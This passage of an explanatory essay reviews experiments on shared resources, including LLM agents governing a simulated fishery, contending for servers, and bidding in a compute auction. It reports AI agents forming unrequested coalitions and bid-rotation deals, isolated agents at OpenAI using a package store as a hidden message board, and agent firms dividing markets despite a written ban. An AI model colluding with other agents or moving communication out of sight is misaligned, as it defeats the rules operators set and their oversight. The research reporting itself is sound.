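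Villagers collected for an average of 4.13 months both times. The gap narrowed only because the most profitable choice fell from an average of 7.66 months to 5.79. This drop occurred mainly because the expected fine made extra months less profitable. Much of the narrowing would have happened even if villagers had ignored the fine.

The average also combines two different outcomes. One of the five groups nearly obeyed the limit and earned 641 pesos a round by the end. The other four earned 296, down from 373. The averages imply that these four groups collected for about 4.4 months each before the limit and 4.9 at the end, which is only slightly worse. Expected fines of about 24 pesos a round explain roughly a third of their drop in earnings. Those fines are a transfer to whoever collects them, like the toll in the server example, rather than an overall loss.

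So the evidence for crowding-out is only a modest increase in collecting in four groups. No group kept playing with neither talk nor a limit, so collecting might have risen anyway, although it had been stable until then. No group had both talk and the limit either, and Cardenas and colleagues propose testing that combination next.

Later experiments with penalties have given mixed results. In a 2003 experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach that supports crowding-out, an investor sent money to a trustee, the experimenters tripled it, and the trustee decided how much to send back. Some investors could threaten a fine if they got back less than they had asked for. Trustees returned the least when an investor demanded a lot and threatened the fine, and the most when an investor could have made the threat but did not. That fits the Indiana result, where fines worked best in groups that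 had chosen them. Whether penalties crowd out cooperation seems to depend a lot on who sets them and what they appear to mean.

Crowding-out also requires a rule that people can break. The villagers could exceed the limit and hope to avoid an inspection. Users can't exceed a rate limit if the server refuses every request over it, although they may try to get around it with a second account.

### AI agents that write their own laws

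In GovSim-SelfGovern, the part of Rehm's study with laws, the software enforces laws in this strict way, but the agents write them. The setting is the same fishery, where each agent needs 7 tons a round. After each harvest the five agents discuss the situation, and each may propose a law as a short computer program. A law can cap catches, take back excess catch, move savings between agents, use a common treasury or expel a member. The software tries each proposal on a copy of the game and rejects invalid ones, such as laws that create resources from nothing. The agents vote on the valid proposals after seeing a summary and a preview of the immediate effects. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round.

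Rehm counts a community as intact if the run reaches round 12 and nobody starves, even if the agents have expelled someone. There were 40 runs of each kind, five for each of eight models.

| Lake | Intact without laws | Intact with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Full capacity | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinks until the sustainable catch is 32.5 tons | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinks until the sustainable catch is 28 tons | 0% | 2.5% |

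The gain of 22.5 percentage points at full capacity could be due to chance. In 12 matched pairs of runs, the community stayed intact only with laws, and in 3 it stayed intact only without them. Taken alone, this difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the p-value to 0.211.

With a sustainable catch of 28 tons, the lake can feed only four agents. The community could have survived by expelling one agent early. The agents proposed such laws but rarely passed them. Across all three lakes, 35.4 per cent of proposed laws capping catches passed, compared with 1.6 per cent of those naming someone for immediate expulsion. Many of the expulsion laws would also have expelled too many agents. On the smallest lake, 91 of 118 would have expelled at least two at once, and only one of the 91 passed.

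The preview influenced the vote. Rehm had the models vote on several versions of one expulsion law taken from a run. When the preview named the agent to be expelled at once, 8.3 per cent of votes were in favour. When the expulsion was delayed to a later round and so did not appear in the preview, 54.7 per cent were. Two-thirds of voters in the delayed version mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so most had not overlooked it. When a note told them who would be expelled later, approval was 32.6 per cent. Whoever designs the ballot therefore has some influence over the rules, even if the users write and pass them all.

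Three changes raised the share of intact communities on the smallest lake, which was 2.5 per cent without them. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised it to 15 per cent, which could still be chance. Extended reasoning raised it to 27.5 per cent, always with the help of expulsions. A treasury of 100 units also raised it to 27.5 per cent, and all five agents survived in ten of the eleven successful runs. The lake was at most 7 tons a round short of what five agents needed, or 84 tons over the whole run, so the treasury could have covered the entire shortage if the agents shared it out. In the other 29 runs they overfished or did not pass a suitable law in time.

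### Elected leaders

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elected leaders to a GovSim fishery. Each round, four candidates each propose a plan, and the other agents elect one of them. Every agent sees the winning plan before deciding how much to catch, but the leader can only persuade them and cannot force them to follow it. The leader also receives the catch figures, reports on them and opens the discussion. A run lasts at most six rounds, and the remaining fish multiply by a random factor between one and three instead of always doubling.

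The candidates' instructions give them different aims. An altruistic candidate puts the group first, a prosocial one values its own catch and the group's, an individualistic one values its own, and a competitive one also wants the others to get little. For comparison, some groups have a permanent leader of one type and others have none. The results for eight GPT-4o agents under instructions to be honest were:

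| Leader | Runs that lasted six rounds | Average rounds | Total catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.9 | 118 |
| Permanent, competitive | 0% | 1.1 | 101 |
| Permanent, individualistic | 40% | 3.2 | 165 |
| Permanent, altruistic | 80% | 5.2 | 182 |
| Permanent, prosocial | 90% | 5.8 | 221 |
| Elected | 63% | 4.5 | 179 |

Faulkner and colleagues report that, across the three models they tested, elected leaders raised the total catch by 55.4 per cent and survival time by 128.6 per cent over groups without leaders. In bigger groups of twenty GPT-4.1 agents, those without a leader emptied the lake in the first round of every run, but 90 per cent of runs with elected leaders lasted to the end.

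Elections do not account for all of the improvement over groups without leaders. Groups with elections also contained four agents with assigned aims, some of them instructed to care about the group, while groups without leaders contained none. Groups with permanent leaders allow a cleaner comparison, because they differed only in the leader's aims. Their survival ranged from 0 to 90 per cent, and those with a competitive leader did no better than groups without a leader. Elections helped mainly because voters usually preferred candidates who cared about the group, and competitive candidates often got no votes. Groups with a permanent prosocial leader did better than groups with elections. But if a group can't be sure of getting such a leader, elections reduce the risk of keeping a bad one.

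GPT-4o kept the fish stock from collapsing in just over half of the original GovSim runs but in none of the later game's baseline runs, although both games gave every agent free access. The later game had more agents and a less predictable fish stock.

### What the baseline predicted

In the Indiana game, the result without rules was −3 per cent, from which one could correctly infer that almost the whole value of the shared market was still available. One could not infer which rule would secure that value. Fines alone left no net gain, while fines the group chose itself brought 93 per cent. The Colombian groups started out almost identical, at 4.32 and 4.39 months, and then diverged.

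Standard theory predicted the villagers' behaviour no better than the baseline did. Without a limit, it predicted that they would spend six months collecting, but they chose little more than four. With the limit, it predicted five months, and four of the five groups came close to that. The assumption of pure self-interest thus fitted most regulated groups better than unregulated ones, so an operator who infers users' motives under a rule from their behaviour without one could be wrong.

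For AI agents, Rehm's results at full capacity allow a comparison model by model.

| Model | Intact without laws | Intact with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 60% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% |

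Four models scored 60 per cent without laws. With laws, three of them reached 100 per cent and the fourth, Mistral Small, fell to 20. Two other models scored zero without laws, and one of them, Haiku, reached 80 per cent with laws. A single run changes a score by 20 points, so small differences mean little, but these changes are all at least 40 points. Someone choosing agents for a governed fishery by their open-access scores would have rejected Haiku and might well have accepted Mistral Small.

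The baseline was a much better guide to the outcome with laws when the lake could not feed everyone. Communities nearly always failed with or without laws, which could change who caught the fish and how fast but not the size of the lake.

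## Servers that refuse requests beyond their capacity

The Colombian villagers could break their limit and hope that nobody inspected them. An operator that controls the supply can instead release no more than the resource can sustain. GovSim's lake can't run down if the operator never releases more than half the stock each month. Even if each of the five agents asks for all 100 tons in a full lake, they get only 50 between them, and greed affects only how those 50 tons are divided. A server is even easier to protect because its capacity returns by itself. The operator only has to refuse requests that the server can't process in the current period.

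### When the guarantee holds

An error in the cap does far more harm to a stock than to a flow. With a fixed cap of 52 tons instead of 50, greedy agents would empty the lake in month five, as the one careless fisher did. A server that admits 4 per cent too many requests is slightly overloaded for that hour and can recover in the next.

The right limit may also change over time. According to *CONCUR* (2026), AI agents alternate between generating text and waiting for other programs, so the memory they need fluctuates even when their number is fixed. A fixed limit therefore wastes memory if it is low and risks overload if it is high. Operators do set limits wrongly, as GitHub's move from flat fees to metered use illustrates.

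The operator must also meter the resources that run out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists several limits on a coding service that are reached at different points, including the tokens (pieces of text) a model can process per minute and the attention of human reviewers. A cap on the number of requests limits neither, since one request can be a hundred times as long as another.

Finally, users must have no way around the cap. A limit on the total is harder to get around than the 2 kWh limit per agent considered for the energy reserve, because an agent that poses as two can take a larger share of a fixed total but can't increase it. Other users may still suffer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that one heavy user can fill a shared queue and starve everyone else while the total stays within its limit.

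### Refused requests come back

A refusal can destroy work if the agent can't resume its task. In April 2026, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues ran 11 coding agents at once on a single Anthropic account (*HiveMind*, 2026). Three failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each. According to *HiveMind*, there was enough capacity for all 11, and starting them five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures.

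They then simulated such agents with and without a scheduler that queues requests and retries failed ones. With ten or more agents, 72 to 100 per cent failed without the scheduler and 0 to 18 per cent with it. The simulated agents gave up at the first serious error, so the benefit would be smaller for agents that already retry. The automatic retries helped most. When the scheduler only limited the number of simultaneous requests, 81.8 per cent of the agents still failed.

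But retries can also overload a server. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a server that can handle 35 requests per step and normally receives 30. Clients repeat any request that has gone unanswered for four steps. By these numbers, once a brief surge pushes the queue to about 140 requests, or four steps' work, every new request arrives at least twice before the server gets to it. The normal load of 30 then becomes 60 or more. The server spends much of its time answering repeats of requests it has already served, so its useful output stays low after the surge has passed.

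The server still has its full capacity but can't recover without help. Its queue is a stock that carries excess requests from one period into the next. Unlike an empty lake, the server can start again once an operator empties its queue. Farahbakhsh and colleagues find that the failure disappears if clients wait longer after each attempt, or if the server handles original requests before repeats. Such failures also occur outside simulations, and *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) calls them a common cause of widely reported cloud outages.

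### Two servers and a late status report

Capacity can also go to waste when every refusal is harmless and no queue forms. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) gave each of 16 agents one job to finish within four rounds. In each round, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. If a server received more jobs than it could process, a lottery decided which ones it refused, and the agents whose jobs were refused could try again in the next round. The agents could not communicate, and each was told to finish its own job.

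Server A was down at first and then recovered. All agents saw the same status report, which was two rounds old.

| Round | Jobs A can process | Jobs B can process | Capacity of A in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

The servers could process 20 jobs in all, enough for everyone. But B alone could process only eight, so at least half the jobs would miss their deadline unless somebody tried A while the report still showed it as down.

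Agents seldom tried server A without a reason. Under the basic instructions, groups of GPT-6 Luna missed 60.9 per cent of deadlines, even though they could see how many requests had succeeded in the previous round. The rate fell to 6.8 per cent when Ezaki and colleagues added 69 words explaining that A might recover once and would then stay up. They did not say when A would recover or tell any agent to try it. A reminder of the existing rules, of similar length, lowered the rate only to 51.6 per cent.

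Software made everyone's choices in the first two rounds, sending all jobs to B, to isolate this discovery stage. Twelve agents then chose freely in the next round. Without the explanation, none of 1,152 decisions by Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 went to A. With the explanation and a longer report that dated each server's status separately, 58.3 per cent of Luna's decisions and 99.3 per cent of Haiku's went to A. With the explanation and a compact report containing the same capacities, the figures were 0.7 and 1.4 per cent.

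Haiku's agents explored more than Luna's. Nearly all of Haiku's agents went to A, leaving B idle in 11 of 12 groups. Haiku's groups finished an average of 6.1 out of a possible eight jobs, compared with 7.5 for Luna's.

### Nine jobs and eight places

For the sharing stage, software also chose in round 2. It sent one agent to A, where the job succeeded, and the other 11 to B, where two did. That left nine jobs and one round. Some groups now saw a record of the success at A and others did not. If a agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs finished is

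min(a, 6) + min(b, 2).

Seven agents at A and two at B would finish eight jobs. If all nine choose A, they finish six, and B does nothing.

In the second outcome, most of the loss from nine agents choosing A comes from their all doing the same thing, not from selfishness. An agent that joins eight others at A has a 6 in 9 chance of success, but it would be certain to succeed at B. Ezaki and colleagues calculated what selfish agents would do if they knew the capacities and the number of jobs left but couldn't coordinate. Each would choose A with a probability of 0.81, and the group would finish 7.29 jobs on average. If every agent uses the same probability, the highest possible average is 7.40 jobs, at a probability of 0.74.

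In the final comparison, five models each played 24 groups of nine, with the explanation and the longer report.

| Model | Jobs finished, no record | Jobs finished, record shared | Requests to A with the record, of 216 | Jobs finished, record and a random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 | 215 | 6.08 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 216 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 | 216 | 7.38 |
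| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 212 | 5.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 | 69 | 7.42 |

The record was accurate and useful, but only Sol clearly finished more jobs because of it. Without it, Sol had sent almost everything to B. Luna and Haiku had already split their requests more evenly, and the record solved one problem for them but led them to crowd A. Sol and Opus, which reasoned at more length than the others, crowded A just as much. Gemini favoured the smaller server for unclear reasons.

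Crowding is costly only under certain conditions. With n jobs left, h rounds to go, and capacities a and b at the two servers, sending everything to A loses

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

jobs. That is two in the case above. With six jobs left, or with nine jobs and a second round, it is zero, and Haiku's groups matched the formula exactly. An operator whose users can wait until the evening has little reason to worry about which server they try first.

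### Different numbers for different agents

For the last column of the table, each agent's prompt also contained a random number between 0 and 1, with no hint about how to use it. Sol and Gemini then spread out their requests and finished about 7.4 jobs. The number had almost no effect on Luna and Haiku. Opus refused to answer in 72 of 216 cases, and the simulation counted these refusals as waiting.

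Seeing a number might have helped the agents even if they did not all see the same one. To test this, Ezaki and colleagues compared groups in which all nine agents saw the same number with groups in which each saw a different one. They used the same 24 numbers equally often in both conditions.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
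| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol sent 160 of 216 requests to A when all the agents in a group had the same number, and 158 when their numbers differed. Agents tended to choose B when their number was high. When the number was shared, most agents in seven groups moved to B together, and each of those groups finished only two to four jobs. When the numbers differed, a few agents in most groups moved to B and the rest stayed with A.

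An explicit rule worked for more models. Sol and Haiku perfectly followed instructions to choose B if an agent's number was below 0.22 and A otherwise, and finished 7.46 jobs. They fell short of eight because the count of agents with numbers below 0.22 varied from group to group.

A rule that covered only the low numbers was less reliable. In one test it reduced Luna's result from 6.25 jobs to 5.25, because more than half of the agents left free to choose also went to B. In a later test, in which agents were also told how many jobs were left, Luna finished 7.67 jobs under the same rule.

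### Asking for a unit or staying out

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, February 2026) studied a simpler choice with a single resource. In each round, three or four agents decide separately whether to request one unit or stay out. They know the capacity and the recent number of requests. If requests stay within capacity, agents that made a request gain a point and those that stayed out lose one. If requests exceed capacity, the gains and losses are reversed. The 43 runs lasted between 30 and 100 rounds.

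With four agents and a capacity of two, groups of larger models such as GPT-4-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exceeded capacity in 72.5 per cent of rounds. Groups of smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 53.8 per cent. If each agent had decided by coin flip, the figure would have been 31.25 per cent, the chance of three or four heads in four flips.

Mori and Johnson suspect that agents which reason alike act at the same time. If the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ, the variance of total demand is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be for N independent agents, so even a small correlation makes extremes more common. But correlation can't be the whole explanation, because the larger models also asked for more than the capacity on average. Overloads occurred in 72.5 per cent of their rounds, and each overload takes at least three requests, so they made an average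 of at least 2.175 requests per round.

Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the comparison between larger and smaller models is weak because the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities that prompts gave the agents. With three agents and a capacity of one, agents prompted to be cautious caused an overload in 25 per cent of rounds, while those prompted to be optimistic caused one in 89 per cent.

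The data also include two figures that can hardly describe the same runs. Of 20 agents in runs with four large models, 19 fell into a category whose members took part in an overload in only 20.6 per cent of rounds on average. But in groups that overload in 72.5 per cent of rounds, the average agent must take part in an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds.

An enforced cap would change what the result means more than any of these doubts. If a server admitted two requests at random and refused the rest, overloaded rounds would use all of its capacity. If the agents chose as before, the larger models would leave capacity idle in at most 27.5 per cent of rounds. The coin-flippers would do so in 31.25 per cent, the share of rounds in which they send fewer than two requests, so the ranking would be reversed. Real agents would probably send requests even more often, since a refused request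 would no longer lose them a point.

A follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), varied the capacity for seven agents that ran on very small models, such as GPT-2. Adding learning and a mix of models increased overloads when there was capacity for fewer than about half the agents, and reduced them when there was more. The result is weak evidence about current agents because the models were so small and only predicted the next number of requests, but it suggests that a comparison at one level of scarcity may not hold at another.

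Evidence on newer models is also mixed. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents choose between two identical roads that slow down as they fill. A daily message named the road that had been emptier the day before. When it also warned that many drivers might switch to that road, agents running GPT-5.4-mini stayed on the crowded one, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Letting the model reason shortened journeys with the warning to 70 to 75 minutes. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, averaged 92 minutes even without the warning. Groups of 20 people who received the warning averaged 62 minutes.

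### Which open-access findings survive

Survival rates and much of the evidence about careless agents lose their meaning once an operator enforces a correct cap. A careless agent can still crowd out others, but it can't ruin the resource. Grok's agents, for example, drew on the energy reserve until it was gone. Under a correct cap, they would have received less each night and done no lasting harm.

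Evidence of excessive caution carries over better to these servers, because a cap doesn't help users who don't ask. Mistral Large 3's agents starved even though the lake could have fed them all, and the agents that never tried server A made a similar mistake. In the capacity game, about a quarter of the agents asked so rarely that their longest wait for a unit averaged 73.5 rounds.

The remedies carry over least to the servers. On the lake, the right action is the same for every agent, so telling them all the sustainable catch helped. On the two servers, no single action is right for all nine agents, because the group loses two jobs if everyone chooses A and six if everyone chooses B. Telling Haiku's agents that nine of them were competing changed nothing. Using identical copies of a careful model helps on the lake but hurts here. Neither server experiment nor the capacity game let agents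 talk, so it is unknown whether discussion would help as much as it did in Indiana.

### What the operator can do

The most direct solution is to assign the jobs. A program that counts the places left on each server could send seven jobs to A and two to B every time. Ezaki and colleagues propose testing an AI coordinator against such a simple scheduler. Either would need current data, because a scheduler that relied on the two-round-old report would send nothing to A. It could avoid this error by occasionally sending a test request to a server listed as down.

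A fresher report helps even without a scheduler. In full runs under the basic instructions, with the previous round's request counts hidden, Luna missed 64.6 per cent of deadlines when the report was two rounds old and none when it was current. Crowding did no harm in those runs because 12 jobs were left when A recovered, and A alone could process 12 in the two remaining rounds. When only one round was left, all of Haiku's agents still went to A with a fresher report, and they finished six jobs.

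If the operator can't assign places, it can make users act differently from one another. Random delays before retries spread requests over time, and the rule with the 0.22 threshold spreads them across servers, with a long-run average of about 7.37 jobs out of eight. The operator can also send users different messages. In the road game with 20 agents, the average journey took 71 minutes when all received plain travel times, 95 when all received the warning instead, and 65 when only five received the warning. Prices can also spread demand, as in Google's internal market for AI chips.

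Companies often run their agents through workflow engines, programs that assign tasks and start them. According to *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits* (2026), none of these engines takes a provider's limit into account when it sends out work. The customer's software therefore starts tasks that the provider will refuse. A queue on the customer's side could hold these tasks until the provider has capacity.

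## An auction for computing time among coding agents

An operator that assigns jobs to servers needs to know which jobs are urgent, but usually only the users know that. An auction can reveal this, because users who badly need a turn should bid more. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) set up such an auction among five coding agents sharing one machine, and told them to rank one another mainly by bid. The newest models largely did, but they also traded favours, built reputations and made side agreements that nobody had asked for.

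Kumar and colleagues cite a similar, earlier incident outside the laboratory, in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that were meant to work in isolation used a shared store of software packages as a message board. The agents invented signals such as HOLD and VETO and held one another to earlier promises.

### How the auction works

Each agent has to rebuild a program from its executable file and documentation. It may not decompile the file, so it must run the program to learn what it does, and it can run commands only during a window on the shared machine. In the standard setting, an agent has 25 minutes and 1,000 credits for each task, and a run has up to four tasks. Each window lasts at most five minutes, so if all five agents' 25 minutes run at the same time, there is only enough machine time for one full window each.

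An agent that needs the machine enters a round of negotiation with the others that are waiting:

1. In a declaration, each agent states the queue position it wants, the length of its window and its bid, and gives its reasons.
2. Each agent may then send private messages to others, who can reply or ignore them.
3. Each agent casts a ballot that ranks all the candidates.
4. The scheduler turns the ballots into a timetable. When one agent finishes, even early, the next one starts.

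Each agent pays its own bid when its window begins, whatever its position, so there is no common clearing price. Unspent credits expire at the end of the task. Waiting in the queue uses up an agent's 25 minutes, but negotiating doesn't.

This is looser than an ordinary auction because the ballots set the order, and no software checks that the highest bidder goes first. Two agents can therefore agree to rank each other highly and carry out the deal through their ballots. The instructions include no rule for breaking ties.

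### What the agents added

Three AI models sorted the behaviour in the negotiations into 21 kinds. The table covers five of them and gives the percentage of rounds in the first task in which each appeared. One round can count in several columns.

| Model | Reciprocity | Reputation | Forming a coalition | Loyalty to a coalition | Shortest job first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 30 | 14 | 11 | 44 |
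| Kimi K3 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 | 6 | 27 | 6 | 26 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 1 | 16 | 9 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Reciprocity means giving way in exchange for a later favour or to repay an earlier one. An agent concerned with reputation chooses its actions based on how others will judge them later. A coalition is an explicit arrangement that covers future rounds. The last column covers an ordinary scheduling rule, running shorter jobs first, which reduces waiting. If a 60-second job goes before a 280-second job, the job that goes second waits 60 seconds instead of 280.

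In one GLM-5.3 run, agent 2 let agent 5 go first in round 3, and agent 5 promised to give way at their next tie. In round 4, both bid 350 credits for a four-minute window. Agent 5 still asked in its messages to go first, but in its private reasoning it put agent 2 first because of the promise. Another agent in a similar position wrote that a commitment doesn't count if it holds only when keeping it has no downside.

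Some of the new rules applied to everyone. A group of Kimi K3 agents broke ties in favour of the shorter window, then the nearer deadline and finally seniority, and still cited this order in round 31. The frequency of making or citing such a rule rose from 33 to 73 per cent over three tasks when agents could revise their bids during the talks, but fell from 48 to 37 per cent when bids were fixed. Kumar and colleagues suggest that endless rebidding gained the agents little, so they relied on rules instead.

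Reciprocity, reputation and coalitions all depended on memory, and dropped to zero when GLM-5.3's agents forgot each round as soon as it ended. This is partly because the instructions barred agents without a record from referring to earlier rounds. But these agents could still make promises about later rounds, and they made none. For agents with memory, the software that condensed old rounds was instructed to keep conditional promises almost word for word, so a cruder memory might support fewer deals.

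Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer frontier models behave this way more than older or smaller ones. The evidence about age is weak, because Kimi K2.6 is the only large model in the table that doesn't behave this way. The evidence about size is stronger, though small models also had fewer chances to make deals. Luna's agents sent private messages in 13 per cent of rounds in the first task, while GLM-5.3's agents did so in 62 per cent. Giving Luna more time to reason changed its scheduling arguments but produced no coalitions.

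### Rich agents and urgent agents

In a further test, one agent started each task with 1,500 credits and the other four with 1,000. With GLM-5.3, the richer agent took first place in 45 per cent of rounds while it had more than two-thirds of its credits left, compared with the 20 per cent expected if all five bidders were equal. Its share fell to 25 per cent when it had between one-third and two-thirds left, and to 11 per cent when it had less than a third, as its average bid dropped from 472 credits to 81.

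Luna's richer agent did better, winning 73 per cent of its rounds overall. When it had most of its budget left, it bid an average of 1,136 credits, more than any rival had. Paying that once would leave it with 364 credits, less than a quarter of its budget, but it still won 53 per cent of rounds when it had less than a third left. Whether a larger budget gives an agent lasting priority seems to depend on how the model spends it.

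Kumar and colleagues also gave agents different deadlines, from 10 to 25 minutes. In the first task, GLM-5.3's agents bid an average of 101 credits when their deadline was close and 46 when it was not. By the third task, they bid 70 when it was close and 225 when it was not, and in the fourth the two averages were nearly equal. Kumar and colleagues think that agents learned to stop bidding on windows that would come too late to be useful. If so, low bids are harder to interpret, because they can come from an agent with plenty of time or from one that has given up.

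### Taking turns

Agents 2 and 5 had agreed to take turns whenever they tied. This resembles bid rotation, in which companies bidding for public contracts secretly agree to "take turns being the winning bidder". The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists it among the common forms of bid rigging. SCARCE also meets most of the conditions that, according to the OECD, make collusion easier: a few similar bidders, no newcomers, identical goods, frequent auctions and a strong focus on price. A company's internal market, such as Google's for AI chips, probably meets more of these conditions than the market of a cloud provider with thousands of different customers.

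Any loss from rotation in SCARCE falls on the other agents. The operator loses no revenue because nobody collects the credits, whereas a procurement cartel takes money from the buyer. Suppose that A, B and C have 1,000 credits each and compete for first place in four rounds. If each bids 250 in every round, they tie and each wins 1⅓ rounds on average. Now A and B agree to alternate, so each bids 500 in its own two rounds and nothing in the others. C loses all four rounds if it keeps bidding 250. It can win one by bidding 501, but its remaining 499 credits are not enough to win another. A and B gain either way, even if C has the most urgent task.

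Bidders with limited budgets have a general reason to do this. *Coordinated Dynamic Bidding in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Budgets* (2023) proves that a group of cooperating bidders can always find a best plan in which at most one of them bids in any round. The proof covers auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so it doesn't apply directly to SCARCE, but the logic is the same because members of the group stop spending their budgets against each other.

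The payment rule also affects how easily a partner can cheat. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) explains why rotation can hold without later punishment when the winner pays only the second-highest bid. The bidder whose turn it is can bid very high at little cost, and a partner who outbids them out of turn would have to pay that high bid. In SCARCE, a high bid costs its full amount, so this protection is expensive. Partners therefore have to rely more on each other's reputation, which fits the finding that coalitions disappeared without memory.

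Willingness to cooperate helps under open access but can undermine an auction. Restraint in GovSim's fishery leaves more fish for everyone, whereas an agent that holds back for a partner in an auction doesn't create any more computing time. The partner gets time sooner, perhaps ahead of a third agent, and the bids are no longer a reliable guide to who needs it most. A developer who picks agents for their good behaviour in a fishery may be picking agents that form coalitions in an auction. Nobody has tested this properly. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model in both Rehm's fishery and SCARCE, emptied the lake in every fishery run without laws and formed no coalitions in SCARCE, but a single model is weak evidence.

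Taking turns can also be harmless or useful. When agents 2 and 5 tied at 350 credits, a third agent had bid 240 and would have come last whichever of them went first, so taking turns only replaced a coin toss and avoided an argument.

Giving way can produce a better timetable than following the bids. In one GLM-5.2 round, the highest bidder offered 300 credits for 200 seconds. Two others had bid 250. One needed 175 seconds and had 175.7 left before its deadline, and the other needed 90 seconds and had about 245 left. Only the highest bidder would have got a full window if the agents had run in order of bids. It ranked the agent with 175.7 seconds left first and itself second, so that both could have a full window. But the instructions forbade agents to disclose their deadlines. Nobody could check the figures either, so a dishonest agent could have won the same concession by inventing a deadline.

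Outright exclusion was rarer. Agents favoured a coalition partner over others with similar claims in 6 per cent of rounds with GLM-5.2, 3 per cent with Kimi K3 and 2 per cent with Opus 5. With fixed bids, the most successful agent took 25 to 28 per cent of first places for the three models with published figures, so no agent came close to monopolising the machine.

Kumar and colleagues say they don't know whether these arrangements improve or worsen the overall results. To find out, they would need to compare missed deadlines and task progress with those under a central scheduler, which they haven't done. The tasks were also so hard that no agent completed one on the first attempt.

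That difficulty probably affected the deals too. Later in the runs, coalitions became less common and bids rose. Kimi K3's median winning bid went from 300 credits to 875. After each task, every agent received a report written under instructions to reject any strategy that had not led to a finished program. Since no agent finished, cooperation looked like a failure, as did every other strategy. One GLM-5.2 agent, which had spent over 1,000 seconds in the queue, blamed "rotation deals" for its missed deadline. Coalitions might last longer in a setting where agents sometimes finish.

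### Penalties for dividing a market

An operator that wants to prevent collusion can forbid it in the prompt or penalize its effects. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulated market. Two AI agents each run a firm that makes two products, and every round they decide how much of each to make. They cannot exchange messages, but they see past prices and their own market shares.

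The experiment replicates a 2024 study in which each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the price of a product was

price = 100 − total output ÷ 2

If the firms compete, each makes 46.7 units of the product that costs it less to make and 26.7 of the other. The price is 63.3 and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, it sells 60 units at 70 and earns 1,800. Each firm thus earns an extra 356 a round by dividing the market, at the expense of its customers.

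Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured this division by concentration, the sum of the squared market shares for a product, and specialisation, the variation in a firm's output across the two products. They compared both with the competitive outcome and assigned each run to a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). In the example, concentration rises from 0.54 under competition to 1 under full division, an excess of 86 per cent. Anything above 80 per cent counts as severe.

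Some runs had no rules against collusion. In others, the prompt contained a ban on coordinating output and dividing the market. In a third group of runs, a program checked the market data every round and could warn a firm, fine it 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round, or suspend it. Firms could return to good standing by diversifying their output again, and notices in the prompt explained how.

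| | No rules | Written ban | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Each column covers 90 runs with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and pairs of these models. Penalties lowered the average tier in all six combinations. The written ban had little effect, and GPT-5 Mini's average tier was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93).

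In theory, a penalty deters collusion when its size times the chance of receiving it at least equals the extra profit. In the example, a 35 per cent fine on 1,800 is 630, so a single fine deters only if its chance is above about 56 per cent. At the full rate, a 20 per cent chance is enough. The Colombian inspectors seldom checked any given villager, whereas this program checked both firms every round. Even so, it had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so the threat alone was rarely enough. The repeated advice to diversify may also have contributed to the effect.

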